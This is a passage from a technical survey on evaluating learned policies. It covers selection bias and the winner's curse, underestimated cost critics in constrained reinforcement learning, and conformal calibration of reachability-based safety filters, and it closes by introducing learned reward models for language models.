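*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) sets an approximate bound in a different way. The tester resamples the log many times, learns a model of the environment from each resample, and sets the bound from the spread of the resulting value estimates. "Bootstrapping" here is the statistical term for this resampling and is unrelated to bootstrapped training targets. In two tests, this and a related method needed far less data than bounds based on importance weights. However, as with ensembles of networks, the spread doesn't reflect mistakes that all the models share.

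Another approach keeps a strict guarantee but avoids importance weights. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) finds the set of value functions whose Bellman errors are consistent with the logged data, and reports the lowest policy value among them. Xie and colleagues' pessimistic method is similar but has to cover every candidate policy, whereas this set only has to contain the true value function of one policy. The bound still depends on realisability, because the search is limited to functions of bounded complexity.

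### What selection does to a bound

All these bounds assume that the test data were not used to choose the policy. In the example of ten equal options, each option has a true value of 0, and its average over 100 trials has a standard error of 1. The usual one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the average minus 1.645. If the option was chosen before the trials, this bound exceeds the true value 5 per cent of the time.

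The bound for the option with the highest average is above 0 whenever at least one of the ten bounds is. This happens with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

This bound averages 1.54 − 1.645, or −0.11. It is false 40 per cent of the time, though it looks very informative. With 100 equal options, it would be false more than 99 per cent of the time and would average 0.86, well above the true value.

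One remedy is to correct for the ten comparisons, as pessimistic methods do, by allowing each option a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. The margin rises from 1.645 to 2.58 standard errors, and the winner's bound averages 1.54 − 2.58 = −1.04.

The tester can instead choose an option using half of the trials and compute the bound from the other half. As with van Hasselt's double estimator, the chosen option's average in the second half has a mean of 0. The bound needs no correction for the number of options, but each average now uses 50 trials and has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{50}$, or 1.41. The bound averages 0 − 1.645 × 1.41, or −2.33.

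| Method | Average bound | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.11 | 40% |
| Correction for ten comparisons | −1.04 | 4.9% |
| Half to choose, half to test | −2.33 | 5% |
| A tenth to choose, the rest to test | −1.73 | 5% |
| Half to choose, then 500 new trials of the winner | −0.74 | 5% |

The correction does better than an even split here because the winner's lucky average offsets much of the correction's larger margin. If one option is far better than the rest, it wins without luck, and the corrected bound is on average 2.58 below that option's true value, compared with 2.33 for the even split. A split that uses only a tenth of the data to choose reduces this gap to 1.73, and a small sample is usually enough to identify an option that is far ahead. When the options are closer together, a small sample makes the tester more likely to pick a worse one.

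The last row of the table has the same total of 1,000 trials, but the second half come after the choice. Those 500 trials can then all go to the winner, which cuts its standard error to 0.45. This isn't possible with logged data, because the number of records for each option is already fixed.

A correction also requires a full count of the comparisons, including every network, setting and random seed that somebody tried and discarded after looking at the test data. This count is unnecessary with a fresh test set, but a test set is fresh only the first time it is used. If designers adjust a policy that failed and test it again on the same data, they are selecting on the test results.

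A program that searches a whole class of policies can make an enormous number of comparisons. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) gives an error bound that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. With five actions in each of 100 states, there are $5^{100}$ policies that always take the same action in the same state. Correcting for all of them multiplies a Hoeffding margin by 7.4, so the tester needs about 55 times as much data to get the same margin as for one policy fixed in advance. This simple correction doesn't work for a class with infinitely many policies, so the proof needs additional structure.

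### Using a model to judge the policy it produced

In business and health care, analysts often train a model to predict outcomes, choose the policy with the best predicted outcome, and report the predicted gain. That prediction tends to be too high, for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse. Economists call this overestimation the winner's curse.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined how common the practice is. They searched ten years of *Management Science*, used a language model to screen 875 titles and abstracts, and read the 111 papers that remained. Of these, 55 learned a policy from data and reported an improvement. Among those 55, 53 used a predictive model to evaluate the policy, and 35 used the same model that had produced the policy. The most common justifications were the model's accuracy (25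 papers) and its stability (19). Nine papers reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the selection of the policy.

#### Why a second model may not help

Data splitting removes the effect of luck, as in the ten-option example. But if two models make the same systematic error, training them on separate data doesn't help. The bias of the predicted value is the evaluation model's average error over the actions the policy takes, and a policy optimised with a similar model tends to take actions that the evaluation model overestimates.

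Bastani and colleagues give an example with unlimited, noise-free data. A treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the strength increases to 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strength. Past treatments were spread evenly over all strengths, and the analyst fits a straight line through the origin.

The fitted line has a mean squared error of only 0.0033, but it predicts the greatest benefit, 0.995, at full strength, where the true benefit is 0. Splitting the data makes no difference, because both halves produce the same line. The firm's estimate for ten-kilometre trips failed in a similar way, but its log held no long trips. Here the data cover every strength, but the region where the line is badly wrong is too small to affect the average error much.

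A flexible model avoids this problem, but designers usually regularise such models, pulling uncertain estimates towards zero or each other. In the paper's second example, an agency sends refugees to location A or B. A person's outcome is $bx$ in either place, where $x$ describes the person and averages 0. Almost everybody in the data went to B.

The model contains one coefficient for $x$ and another for the additional effect of $x$ at location B. The data show that the two add up to $b$, but contain little information about how $b$ is divided between them. Regularisation splits it evenly, so the model predicts $bx$ at B, which is correct, and $bx/2$ at A. For people with negative $x$, the model therefore predicts a better outcome at A. The resulting policy sends them there, and the model predicts an average gain of about $0.2b$, although the true gain is zero. A second model fitted to separate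 data splits $b$ in the same way and predicts the same gain.

If a fixed share of people goes to A, enough data would eventually correct this model. But its accuracy test results can look excellent long before then, because so few test cases come from A.

#### A simulation with no possible gain

Bastani and colleagues then built a simulation of refugee resettlement in the United States, modelled on a real matching programme. It had 43 locations, 33,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Because each location had the same effect on everyone, all assignments that filled every place had the same expected employment rate.

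Over 250 repetitions, evaluation with the predictive model produced false gains of around 60 per cent for the type of model used in the original matching study. Published estimates of gains in real programmes range from 22 to 75 per cent. Two other types of model showed smaller false gains. Retraining the evaluation model on resampled data removed none of the false gain for one type of model, only part of it for another, and most of it for the third. However, the same approach left large errors for the third type in other versions of the simulation.

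Importance weighting was correct on average, but with 43 locations and 1,000 people its estimates varied too much to be useful. Bastani and colleagues therefore consider medium-sized datasets the most dangerous, because they are large enough to produce a model that looks accurate and stable but too small for a weighted estimate to reveal its errors. They recommend against evaluating policies with predicted outcomes alone. They favour weighted or doubly robust estimates on held-out data, and learning methods that either search fewer policies or aim for an improvement that a later test can confirm.

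#### The refugee data re-examined

The simulation shows that the evaluation method can report large gains where none exist. It doesn't show that this happened in the original study, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. They sent their criticism to the researchers behind that study, who responded with new estimates from the real data. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied weighted and doubly robust methods to the original assignments. The observed employment rate was 33.7 per cent, and the estimated gains were:

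| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model alone | 13.2 | – |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, using observed match rates | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse didn't drive the original results. They suggest that regularisation may have pulled the highest predictions down, which would offset the effect of selection. They also repeated the analysis with newer data, different ways of assigning people and different estimates of the historical probabilities. Of the 30 intervals they report for weighted and doubly robust estimates, six include zero.

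Most of the new estimates are positive and similar in size to the model's prediction, which makes it less likely that the gain was entirely false. They are much weaker evidence that the prediction was accurate. The first doubly robust interval is 28 points wide, so it is compatible with a true gain well below 13.2 points. The corresponding one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is −2.3 points. With observed match rates, it is 2.6 points, but an agency that wants to rely on a bound has to pick the method before seeing the results. The 30 intervals also share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations.

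#### Choosing a policy that a test can confirm

A policy that differs greatly from the behaviour policy is hard to evaluate, because few logged decisions match it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) presents a method that accounts for this when choosing the policy. It balances the expected improvement against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error in the later test.

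With one treatment and a control, the method starts from the behaviour policy and shifts each person's probability of treatment in proportion to the expected effect divided by the variance of that person's estimated effect, stopping if the probability reaches 0 or 1. Suppose two people would benefit equally, but the noise in their outcomes has a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, treating both gives an expected z-score of 2. Changing almost only the second person's treatment raises it to 10, because leaving the first person's treatment mostly to chance keeps that person's noise out of the comparison, but it also gives up nearly half the expected improvement.

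Bastani and colleagues tried the method on data from a trial that had randomly assigned about 680,000 pharmacy customers to receive one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination, or no message. They trained a model on 474,667 people and kept 203,429 for testing. According to the model, choosing the message with the best predicted result for each person would increase the vaccination rate by 20 per cent. Importance weighting on the test data gave an estimated increase of 3.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

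One policy from the new method had a similar estimated increase of 3.5 per cent, which was significant at the 95 per cent level. Another achieved about half that increase and was significant at the 99 per cent level. The original policy gave each person one fixed message, which matched the message they received in the trial only about 4.5 per cent of the time. The new policies overlapped more with the trial because they made some choices at random.

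These results illustrate why randomised policies are easier to test, but the stated confidence may be too high. Bastani and colleagues seem to have used the test results to choose which two policies to compare, which is again selection on the test data. In practice, they recommend choosing one policy before the test. The comparison is also with random messages, so it doesn't show that a personalised policy beats sending everyone the single best message.

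In a separate refugee simulation, the predictive model again predicted large gains whether or not any were possible. When no gains were possible, no policy from the new method passed the significance test. When small gains were possible, some of its policies passed at the 99 per cent level, but the policy with the highest predicted gain did not.

### A treatment policy for sepsis

In a well-known 2018 study, Komorowski and colleagues used intensive-care records to learn a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy recommended doses of both. They trained hundreds of candidate models, kept the one whose policy had the highest estimated lower bound on its value, and then evaluated that policy by importance weighting on records from a second database.

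Evaluating on a second database addresses the luck of picking one model out of hundreds, but not hidden confounding or large weights. Gottesman and colleagues raised both problems in 2018 for sepsis policies of this kind. Doctors may base a dose on signs that the records don't contain, and an estimate for thousands of patients can depend mostly on the few whose treatment happened to match the new policy.

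In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the policy's recommendations for individual patients, which can't be determined from a bound on its average value. Komorowski and colleagues published a more detailed account of their methods the same year. More detail can help others check the analysis, but it can't supply missing reasons for past doses or increase the number of patients whose treatment matched the policy.

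## Setting safety limits from a learned value function

A policy with a high average return can still do serious harm, so designers often set a separate limit on harm. Two kinds of learned value function help enforce this limit. A cost critic predicts the total harm still to come, and the program compares the prediction with a budget. A reachability value predicts how close the system will come to failure, and the program treats every state with a positive value as safe.

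### Harm budgets

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return $J_R$ among those whose expected discounted cost $J_C$ stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Ignoring discounting, the delivery firm might assign each near miss in traffic a cost of 1 and set a limit of 25 a month. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy that causes no near misses for 39 months and 1,000 in the next still meets it.

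Suppose the firm considers ten delivery policies, each of which actually causes 26 near misses a month. The firm's estimates of this number have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each policy has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to meet the budget, but there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will. The estimates for policies that pass are about 1.5 near misses too low on average. Adding safe, slow policies may not help, because the firm picks the policy with the highest return among those that pass, and reckless policies often earn more.

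The same selection occurs during training. When a policy exceeds its budget, the program adjusts the policy to lower its predicted cost. In Q-learning, the cost critic's target then becomes $c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$, where $c$ is the immediate cost. This minimum biases predicted costs downwards, just as the maximum biases predicted rewards upwards.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, apply the actor-critic proof of overestimation in reverse. They conclude that small policy updates lead the critic to underestimate costs, provided that it doesn't already overestimate the cost of the actions that would be chosen using the true values. They also compared the critics' predictions in two standard constrained methods with average costs over 1,000 episodes, and the predictions were consistently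 too low in every environment they show.

### A memory of unsafe states

Their remedy, MICE, stores the states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. It then adds an artificial cost to states that resemble the stored ones. The program compresses each state to a shorter list of numbers, finds the ten nearest stored states, and computes

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2 + 0.001}}$$

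where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of them. If all ten are identical to the current state, the result is 3.16. It falls to 0.95 if all ten are 0.1 away, and to 0.10 if they are 1 away. After rescaling these numbers, the program trains the cost critic towards $c + w\,c^I + \gamma Q_C(s',a')$.

The weight $w$ keeps the correction from growing too large. If $e_n$ is the estimated cost minus the measured cost after update $n$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

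$$w_{n+1} = \max\Big\{\gamma^n\Big(w_n - \frac{\eta\,e_n}{c^I}\Big),\,0\Big\}$$

An underestimate makes $e_n$ negative, which raises the weight. But the factor $\gamma^n$ shrinks the correction over time, whether or not the critic has become accurate. At a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^n$ falls below 0.01 after 459 updates.

The memory contains only hazards the program has run into, so the program can't use it to detect new kinds. For applications such as driving, where unsafe experience is very harmful, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from logged data.

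#### What Gao and colleagues prove

The first guarantee is that the cost estimates converge to the optimal cost values if the program stores them in a table and keeps updating them for every state and action indefinitely. The proof relies on the artificial cost fading away. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks or limit the error at any particular point in training.

Their second guarantee bounds the cost of the policy after an update:

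$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $I$ is the new policy's expected total artificial cost, and $\varphi$ limits how far one update can change the policy. $A_{\max}$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's action once and then following the old policy.

The experiments use $\varphi = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the last term 1,400 times $A_{\max}$. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if it is below 100. With a budget of 25 and a small $I$, that requires $A_{\max}$ to be below about 0.054.

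The bound is lower by $I$ than the corresponding one for CPO, an earlier constrained method. However, it assumes that the update satisfies the constraint computed from true costs. The algorithm has only the critic's estimates, and if these are too low, the update can violate the constraint undetected. The proof also treats the average artificial cost as the same over the old and new policies' states.

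#### What they measure

The main experiments cover four navigation tasks and four simulated robots with speed limits. They use a cost budget of 25 and six random seeds per method. On the robots, MICE stayed within the budget throughout training. On the navigation tasks, it exceeded the budget much less than the other methods, and its returns were similar or higher. Its cost estimates also came close to the measured costs.

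Adding a fixed amount to every cost worked less well than adding the artificial cost. Gao and colleagues tried constants of 3, 5 and 15, and all three lowered returns. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger constant didn't reliably make the policy safer. On two navigation tasks, they also tried taking the larger of two critics' estimates, where clipped double Q-learning takes the smaller. This reduced the underestimation, but by less than MICE did.

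These results are all averages from simulated training runs. They are good evidence that the memory helps, but they don't show how often a finished policy would exceed its budget.

### An upper bound from several cost critics

A program that learns from logged data can't discover an underestimated hazard by running into it. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, therefore train several cost critics and compare a deliberately high estimate with the budget:

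$$Q_C^{\text{upper}}(s,a) = \bar Q_C(s,a) + k\,\mathrm{sd}\big(Q_C^1(s,a),\dots,Q_C^E(s,a)\big)$$

The program averages this estimate over the starting states. It adjusts the policy to increase reward if the average is well below the budget, and to reduce cost if the average is well above it. Near the budget, it combines the two adjustments after removing from each the part that directly opposes the other. A further penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy.

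Guo and colleagues tested the method on logs from four simulated robots with speed limits. The table shows costs on a scale where anything up to 1 is within the limit:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| CPQ, which also raises cost estimates | 0.00 | 14.7 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Imitating the log | 4.36 | 19.04 | 12.14 | 5.38 |

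Of the seven methods compared, only theirs met the limit on all four robots. CPQ uses a pessimistic cost critic and still missed the limit on HalfCheetah by a wide margin. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the upper estimate, because their method differs from the others in several other ways.

Guo and colleagues don't prove a failure rate for their "upper confidence bound", despite its name. As with other ensembles, the spread doesn't capture errors that the critics share. With the correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example, $k$ would have to be about 4.9 for the estimated cost to be too low only 5 per cent of the time. Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, $k$ has to be set by comparing predicted costs with measured ones.

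They do prove that a policy close enough to the behaviour policy can't cost much more. If no step costs more than 1, the allowed increase is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\kappa$ limits the difference between the two policies, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For $\kappa = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 1,414, although the largest possible cost is 100. Keeping the increase below 1 would require a $\kappa$ of less than five billionths. The low costs in the table are therefore a measured result that this theorem doesn't explain.

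### Reachability values

A budget suits harms that add up, such as wear or minor delays. For a collision, the closest approach matters more than any total. Engineers describe the danger by a margin $l(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and count the system as having failed if the margin reaches 0. The reachability value of a state is the smallest margin that the system will meet under the best possible control:

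$$V(x) = \max_\pi\,\min_{t}\, l(x_t)$$

Suppose an electric bike brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and a wall is 7 metres ahead. At 5 metres per second the bike needs 5 metres to stop, so the value is 2. At 6 metres per second it needs 7.2 metres, so the value is −0.2 and a crash is unavoidable. If a learned value function is 0.5 too high everywhere, it gives the state at 6 metres per second a value of 0.3, and the program treats that state as safe.

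Reachability values satisfy a Bellman equation in which a minimum replaces the sum:

$$V(x) = \min\big\{l(x),\ \max_u V(x')\big\}$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows control $u$. A computer can solve this on a grid for systems with up to about six state variables. The grid becomes too large beyond that, so researchers train neural networks instead.

A learned value function is often used in a safety filter. The system follows its ordinary controller while the predicted next state has a positive value, and otherwise switches to a safe policy, which picks the control with the highest predicted value. Underestimated values can make the filter override the ordinary controller unnecessarily, while overestimated values can let it continue into danger. The system is therefore more likely to enter dangerous states whose values are overestimated. The safe policy also favors overestimated states,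 because it picks the highest prediction.

As with rewards, the learned value can be compared with the true value under perfect control or under the learned safe policy. Perfect control might avoid a crash that the learned policy would not. The calibration should use the margin the learned policy achieves, because that policy will do the braking.

### Calibrating a learned reachability value

Conformal prediction turns a sample of known errors into a margin for new predictions. It needs no assumptions about how the network works. For a reachability value $\hat V$, the procedure is:

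1. Fix the network and the safe policy.
2. Draw $N$ states independently from a chosen distribution.
3. Simulate the safe policy from each state and record the smallest margin, $J(x)$.
4. Set $\delta$ to the largest error $\hat V(x) - J(x)$ in the sample, or to 0 if no error is positive.
5. Trust only states with $\hat V(x) > \delta$.

Here $\delta$ is a correction in the units of the value function, whereas in earlier sections it was a failure probability.

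If the safe policy fails from a trusted state, then $J(x)$ is 0 or less and $\hat V(x)$ is above $\delta$, so the error is larger than $\delta$. The probability that all $N$ samples miss the fraction $\varepsilon$ of states with the largest errors is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If at least one sample is in this group, $\delta$ is at least as large as the group's smallest error, so at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states can have errors larger than $\delta$.

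This limits the share of all states that are both trusted and unsafe. If only a tenth of all states are trusted, the failure rate among them could be ten times as high. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, use a stronger guarantee that applies to the trusted states themselves. With confidence at least $1-\beta$,

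$$\Pr\big(V(x) \le 0 \mid \hat V(x) > \delta\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The violation rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of trusted states that may be unsafe, and $\beta$ is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the whole statement false.

#### The number of clean runs

A tester can check the stronger guarantee by fixing $\delta$, drawing new states from the trusted set and simulating each one. If the true failure rate were above $\varepsilon$, the chance of $N$ runs without a failure would be below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To keep that at or below $\beta$, the tester needs

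$$N \ge \frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the tester needs 13,809 independent runs without a failure. A system that passes could still fail an average of ten times in 10,000 starts.

A cleverer analysis of the same runs can't lower this number. With fewer runs, a system with a failure rate just above 0.001 would produce a clean record more than one time in a million, and any rule that accepts a clean record would then accept it too often. Other requirements need the following numbers of clean runs:

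| Permitted violation rate | $\beta$ = 0.05 | $\beta$ = one in a million | $\beta = 10^{-16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,375 | 3,666 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 13,809 | 36,823 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 138,149 | 368,396 |

Raising the confidence from 95 per cent to near certainty takes only about 12 times as many runs. Each tenfold cut in the violation rate takes about ten times as many runs. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes the method attractive for complex systems.

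A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 16,700 runs instead of 13,809. The tester can't simply switch to the larger number after an unexpected failure and continue, because that gives the system a second chance to pass.

#### Valid but empty safe sets

Feng and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 and $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$, and compare ways of training the value function. One method trains the network only to satisfy the reachability equation. Another copies approximate values from simulations in which a program tries many control sequences and keeps the best. Their own method combines the two. The table shows the verified safe set as a percentage of the state space:

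| System | State variables | Equation only | Simulated values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a control setting | 0 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3 | 43.0 | 93.7 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Network of linked variables | 40 | 38.2 | – | 97.1 |

The exact safe set for the drone is 26.2 per cent, so the combined method recovers almost all of it. The network trained only on the equation produced a far larger safe set, and calibration rejected all of it, because calibration can detect a poor value function but can't repair it. The zeros are valid, since trusting an empty set can't harm anyone, but they are useless for running a drone or a car.

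Penalising dangerous errors more heavily during training can make the later correction smaller. Feng and colleagues add a final training stage that increases the penalty for labelling an unsafe state as safe. For the racing car, omitting this stage reduced the verified set from 76.1 to 66.5 per cent.

#### The price of a correction

Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, measured the drawbacks of a correction on a problem with three vehicles that must avoid each other. They calibrated on 3 million simulated starts and ignored the worst 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of errors, so that a few outliers wouldn't shrink the safe set too much. They then tested three levels of aggressiveness for a filter that changes the ordinary controller's commands as little as possible.

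| Controller | Correction | Unsafe starts labelled safe | Safe starts labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | No | 0.8–2.2% | 0% |
| Filter | Yes | 0% | 6.8–16.0% |
| Safe policy alone | No | 0% | 0.4% |
| Safe policy alone | Yes | 0% | 7.4–11.2% |

The correction removed the dangerous errors but also rejected up to a sixth of the starts. Every figure in the full results is a multiple of 0.2 per cent, which is consistent with 500 runs. If there were 500, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

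In the uncorrected rows, the value function made no dangerous errors when the safe policy controlled the vehicles, but it did when the filter controlled them. Kim and colleagues calibrated with the safe policy, so the probability they computed doesn't automatically apply to the filter.

### What the calibrated guarantee covers

The violation rate is an average over the distribution the tester drew the states from. Suppose one trusted state in 10,000 lies in a region where the safe policy always crashes. A test with 13,809 runs has a 25 per cent chance of missing that region. The guarantee of at most one failure in 1,000 would still be true, but a bike whose daily route led into the region would crash every day.

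In milder cases, the coverage ratio from logged data limits how much the violation rate can rise between testing and use. If the system in use visits each trusted state at most 50 times as often as the tester sampled it, a violation rate of 0.001 in testing can rise to at most 0.05. An optimiser may exceed any such ratio, because it returns to whichever state offers the most reward, even if the learned value there is wrong. A later search for high-scoring routes therefore needs its own test, with starting states drawn from the routes it finds.

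The guarantee also has a time limit. Feng and colleagues compute the racing car's value over one second, then run a safety filter for 25 seconds. Each second begins where the last one ended, so the one-second guarantee doesn't determine the failure rate over 25 seconds. If each second instead started from a new state drawn from the tested distribution, with a failure rate of 0.001, the total over 25 seconds would be about 2.5 per cent.

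Finally, the guarantee applies only to the simulator. Suppose the real bike brakes at 2.25 metres per second squared instead of the simulated 2.5. At 5 metres per second, it needs 5.56 metres to stop. With a wall 5.4 metres ahead, the simulated bike stops with 0.4 metres to spare, but the real one hits the wall. More simulated runs would not reveal the error, because they would all use the same wrong braking rate. $\beta$ accounts only for bad luck in drawing the sample, so a $\beta$ of $10^{-16}$ is far smaller than the remaining doubt about the system.

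### Using several calibrated filters

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five reachability networks for a simulated car that overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Tabbara and colleagues calibrated each on 10,000 states, and chose a correction that about 6 per cent of new errors should exceed. They then ran 50 trials with each filter:

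| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | All five | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.61 | 2.37 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.16 | – | – |
| Trials with a violation | 8% | 22% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 46% |

A violation is a collision or leaving the road. Using any of the filters was much safer than using none, and the ensemble did nearly as well as its best member, even though it included model 2. But a violation rate of 4 per cent is two trials out of 50, which at 95 per cent confidence is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 per cent. There were too few trials to rank the ensemble against the better single models.

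The ensemble's rule is also less cautious than it may seem, because the car keeps its ordinary controller as long as any of the five corrected values is positive. The filter therefore relies on the highest of five lower bounds. If each bound is too high 6 per cent of the time, the highest could be too high up to 30 per cent of the time.

Model 2 had the largest correction and the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its filter switched so early that the safe policy had to act in states it had rarely seen in training. A large correction is also a sign of an inaccurate value function, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Across all the models, more cautious thresholds didn't steadily reduce violations.

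Changing the threshold also undermines the calibration. Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration states and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. But a new correction makes the filter switch at different times, which leads the car into different states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second stage that runs the complete system from new starts and counts the failures. If no run out of $N$ fails, their formula reduces to the calculation above. This second stage is the better basis for a decision because it tests the filter, the ordinary controller and the safe policy together over whole trips.

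### Thresholds that adapt during operation

A fixed correction can't respond when conditions change. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, update it at every step. Their filter compares the value predicted for the last action with the target computed from the state that followed. It counts an error if the target is lower than the prediction by more than the current correction. Then it adjusts a working error rate $\alpha_t$:

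$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the long-run error rate that the user accepts, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. The next correction is the past shortfall that only a fraction $\alpha_{t+1}$ of the recorded ones exceed. Errors therefore make the filter more cautious, and a long run without errors makes it less so.

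Take $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and the starting value of $\alpha_t$ all as 0.05. Two errors in a row push $\alpha_t$ below zero, and the filter then switches to the safe policy for about 20 steps. Whatever the data, the average error rate over $T$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

With these settings, that comes to 15 per cent after 200 steps, 7 per cent after 1,000 and 5.2 per cent after 10,000. The method doesn't need exchangeable data, which is an advantage for a moving vehicle.

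However, an error here means the learned value was inconsistent with its next prediction. If both are too high by similar amounts, the filter counts no error. The guarantee also covers only the average, so errors can cluster, and one at the wrong moment can be fatal. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and don't claim that the "safe policy" is actually safe. In tests on a simulated car and a navigation task, their filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The filter is a useful addition to a system that has already passed a test of whole trips, but it can't replace that test.

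### Deciding whether to deploy

The tester should write down the required bound before seeing any results. For the delivery firm, the decision could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the limit.** The firm expects 10,000 trips a year and accepts an average of one collision at most, so the violation rate per trip must be no more than 0.0001. With $\beta$ at one in a million, that takes 138,149 clean runs. A harm budget needs an upper bound on average cost instead. If a run can cost anything from 0 to 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires 59,915 runs for a margin of 5 at 95 per cent confidence.
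2. **Freeze the whole system.** This includes the network, the correction, the ordinary controller, the safe policy and the rule for switching between them. Every test run lasts as long as a real trip.
3. **Draw starts from the planned use.** The firm samples routes, loads, speeds and weather in the proportions it expects. Separately, it searches for failures on purpose, and excludes any conditions in which it finds them.
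4. **Measure the gap between simulation and reality.** Supervised trials on a closed course show how much smaller the real margins are than the simulated ones. The firm adds a justified allowance to $\delta$ and repeats the test with new samples.
5. **Compare the bound with the limit.** If the bound meets the limit, the firm deploys the system only in the conditions it tested.

The remedy for a bound that is too loose depends on the cause. If no runs failed but there were too few of them, the remedy is more runs, provided that the plan allowed for them. If some runs failed, the remedy is to use a smaller trusted set or a better value function, then test again on new samples. If the trusted set is empty, the learned value can't support the decision at all.

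In the meantime, the firm needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the learned value. For the bike, this could be a speed cap. At 4 metres per second, even weak braking of 2 metres per second squared stops it within 4 metres, so an independent sensor only has to detect obstacles reliably at 5 metres and apply the brakes without delay. If no such fallback exists, a person should stay in control. Raising the permitted violation rate after a disappointing test would defeat the purpose of setting it.

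After deployment, collisions should be too rare to give an early warning, so the firm has to monitor more frequent events:

- **Near misses.** Suppose the tests predicted a margin below half a metre on 1 per cent of trips. In 1,000 trips the firm expects ten, and 19 or more would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Repeated checks need a stricter alarm level, because each is another chance of a false alarm.
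- **Prediction errors.** The firm compares predicted margins with the margins that the bikes actually achieve. It looks separately at the highest predictions and at states close to the threshold.
- **Switches to the safe policy.** A sudden rise may mean that conditions have become harder. A sudden fall may mean that the value function has started to miss danger.
- **Unfamiliar states.** The firm records how often bikes meet speeds, loads or road layouts that were rare or absent in the tests.

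The firm should decide in advance how to respond to each alarm, such as by automatically returning the bikes to the speed cap. New brakes, a retrained network or a different delivery area also invalidate the test result, and the bikes should run on the fallback until the firm has repeated the test.

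## Relying on learned reward scores for language models

The delivery firm can compare its predictions with what happened because it can count points and collisions. The quality of a chatbot's answer is much harder to measure, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.

The training data are comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then usually assumes that the chance of preferring answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

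$$\Pr(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_2)-r(y_1))}}$$

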